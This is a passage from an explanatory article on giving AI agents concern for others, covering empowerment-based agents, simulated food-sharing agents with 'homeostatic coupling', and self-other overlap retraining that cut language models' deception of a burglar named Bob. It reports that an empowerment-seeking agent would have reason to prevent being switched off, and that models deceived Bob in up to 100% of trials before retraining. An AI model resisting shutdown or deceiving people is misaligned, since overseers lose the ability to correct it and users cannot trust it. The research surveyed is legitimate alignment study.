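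3. Other agents can increase its empowerment by sharing information and resources, so it has a reason to keep them safe and capable.
4. If it works with them closely enough, it may begin to treat them as part of itself.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot that can move to any of eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits. If someone locks it in one room, its empowerment falls to 0.

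Switching the robot off also reduces its empowerment to 0 bits, so an agent designed to stay empowered would have a reason to prevent that. The proposal would therefore deliberately give AI the survival drive that Hinton worries it will develop by itself. Boudry, who compared AI to domesticated animals, wants developers to keep the instinct for self-preservation out.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that dominating others is often self-defeating because it closes off futures that cooperation would have opened. This reason to cooperate is a form of reciprocity, and it lasts only while people remain useful to the agent. Concern might last longer if the agent came to regard people as part of itself. But in their account, people count as part of the agent by being reliable and well coordinated with it, which could give the agent a reason to make them more predictable.

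### Feeling another's hunger

Simulations provide some evidence for a narrower claim, that an agent will help when another's distress counts as its own. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based a game on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent has food, and on each turn it either eats or feeds a partner that has no other food. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy each turn unless it gets food. Low energy causes about 3 units of discomfort, compared with 0.05 for high energy.

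Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Feeding the partner exposes the agent to the 10% risk, so a selfish agent should eat. Yoshida and Man then made half the partner's discomfort count as the agent's own, which reverses the choice:

| Expected discomfort after one turn | Agent eats | Agent feeds partner |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only its own | 0.05 | 0.35 |
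| Adding half the partner's | 1.55 | 0.37 |

In training, agents with this coupling learned to share, and both partners survived much longer. Agents that could see the partner's energy level but had no coupling did not learn to help. Agents that had the coupling and could see the energy level learned to feed the partner mainly when it was hungry. Agents also needed the coupling to learn to help in two games where they had to fetch and carry food.

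In another version, the agent had to work out its partner's energy from an outward expression. It first learned how its own expressions matched its own energy, then applied this to the partner. In one environment, pairs lasted about 2,800 steps on average when the agent had both this skill and the coupling, and about 340 with the skill alone. But the method relied on both agents expressing themselves in exactly the same way, so a robot couldn't use it to learn what a human frown means.

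Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result with a much simpler agent that followed hand-written rules, so that anyone could inspect each step. The agent passed on its food only if its partner's distress counted at least 91% as much as its own, and it stopped helping when Sanyal removed this coupling or gave it a false reading of the partner's energy. Helping left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19. In a longer task, the agent had to carry food down a corridor. When living and moving used more energy, no coupling strength that Sanyal tried saved the partner.

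These experiments separate predicting someone's needs from caring about them, but do not show that vulnerability produces care. All the agents were vulnerable, and the ones without coupling let their partners starve. The concern came from the coupling, which the researchers built in. Sanyal acknowledges that information about the partner could not have influenced the uncoupled agent's choices, because coupling was the only way the design allowed it to do so.

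The agents also responded to a signal of distress, so Byrnes's objection to Silver applies here too. A more capable agent could suppress the signal without feeding anyone.

### Retraining the models we have

Asking today's language models to be kind would be much easier. Crable reports that Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, has found it disturbingly easy to prompt models into acting like psychopaths. Prompts that encourage empathy work less well and tend to make the models merely neutral.

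Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to change the models internally instead. They drew on evidence that the brains of unusually altruistic people respond more similarly to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model a sentence in which it plans to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. They also give it a matching sentence about a burglar called Bob.
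2. They record the numbers inside one layer of the model as it processes each sentence.
3. They calculate the average squared difference between the two sets of numbers. If the sets were (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), this would be 0.16.
4. They adjust the model to make the difference smaller, and repeat.

In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. The researchers counted sending him to the wrong room as deception. They also tested the retrained models on a story about a treasure hunt. Before retraining, all three models had deceived Bob in that story almost every time.

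| Model | Deception before | When told to be honest | After retraining | Treasure hunt, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 73% | 17% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |

These models are now old, and Mistral's honesty hardly carried over to the treasure hunt. But retraining worked far better than asking the models to be honest, and the larger models kept the improvement in a story they had not trained on. The larger models' scores on a general test of ability fell by about 5%, while Mistral's did not.

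The experiment measured honesty towards a burglar, which is an odd way to measure concern, because someone who cared about the owner of the house would not help either thief. The models may also have learned a simpler habit, such as always naming the room with the valuable object, because that is the answer they would give themselves. They had not all simply confused themselves with Bob, since in a separate test two of them still answered perfectly when asked where he thought an object was, even though he and the model had seen it in different places. Researchers could test for concern by offering a model a reward for hurting someone in a way that doesn't require a lie.

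### What concern costs a competitor

Some of this research has relied on small grants. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, helped fund both Man's simulations and the self-other overlap experiments. AE Studio, where Carauleanu and colleagues work, also helped fund the overlap experiments. Retraining all three models in those experiments, five times each, took about 65 minutes on a single chip, so any frontier company has the computing power to try it.

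The larger cost would come from the opportunities a caring agent turns down. Suppose a sales agent gives customers' losses half as much weight as its company's profits. It will still make a sale that earns the company £100 and costs the customer £150, because it counts the customer's loss as only £75. It will refuse a sale that earns £100 and costs the customer £300, because it counts that loss as £150. If one in ten possible sales is of the second kind, the agent's concern costs the company an average of £10 per possible sale, and a rival with a ruthless agent earns that money instead. If the law made companies compensate customers for such losses, the rival would lose £200 on each of those sales.

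People will pay for concern that benefits them. A family choosing a robot to look after a grandfather wants it to care about him, but a landlord choosing an agent to negotiate rents has no selfish reason to want it to care about his tenants. Competition could therefore produce agents that are kind to their users and indifferent to everyone else. As with the hazard externality, the harm would fall mainly on people who had no say in the purchase.

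A rival without concern for people might not be faster. Christov-Moore and colleagues think that vulnerability would also make agents better at handling unfamiliar situations. If they are right, companies would want it even if they didn't care about safety. Nobody has shown this for a commercially useful system. The drawbacks measured so far are the 5% loss in the two larger language models and, in Sanyal's much simpler simulation, the loss of about a third of the helper's final energy.

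The main drawback of Byrnes's approach is the time it would take. He expects that once one group has built a brain-like AI, many others will be able to within a year or two, perhaps within months. A group that stopped to work out the right social drives could lose its lead to one that wrote a simpler reward function. Even if the first group succeeded, he expects competitive pressure would replace generous agents with selfish ones.

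Researchers can reduce the delay by doing this work before anyone needs it and publishing the results, so that each company doesn't have to start from scratch. Damasio has patented his idea, and having to pay for a licence could discourage companies from using it. Free publication would avoid that problem, but a company would still lose the profitable sales its kinder agent refused to make.
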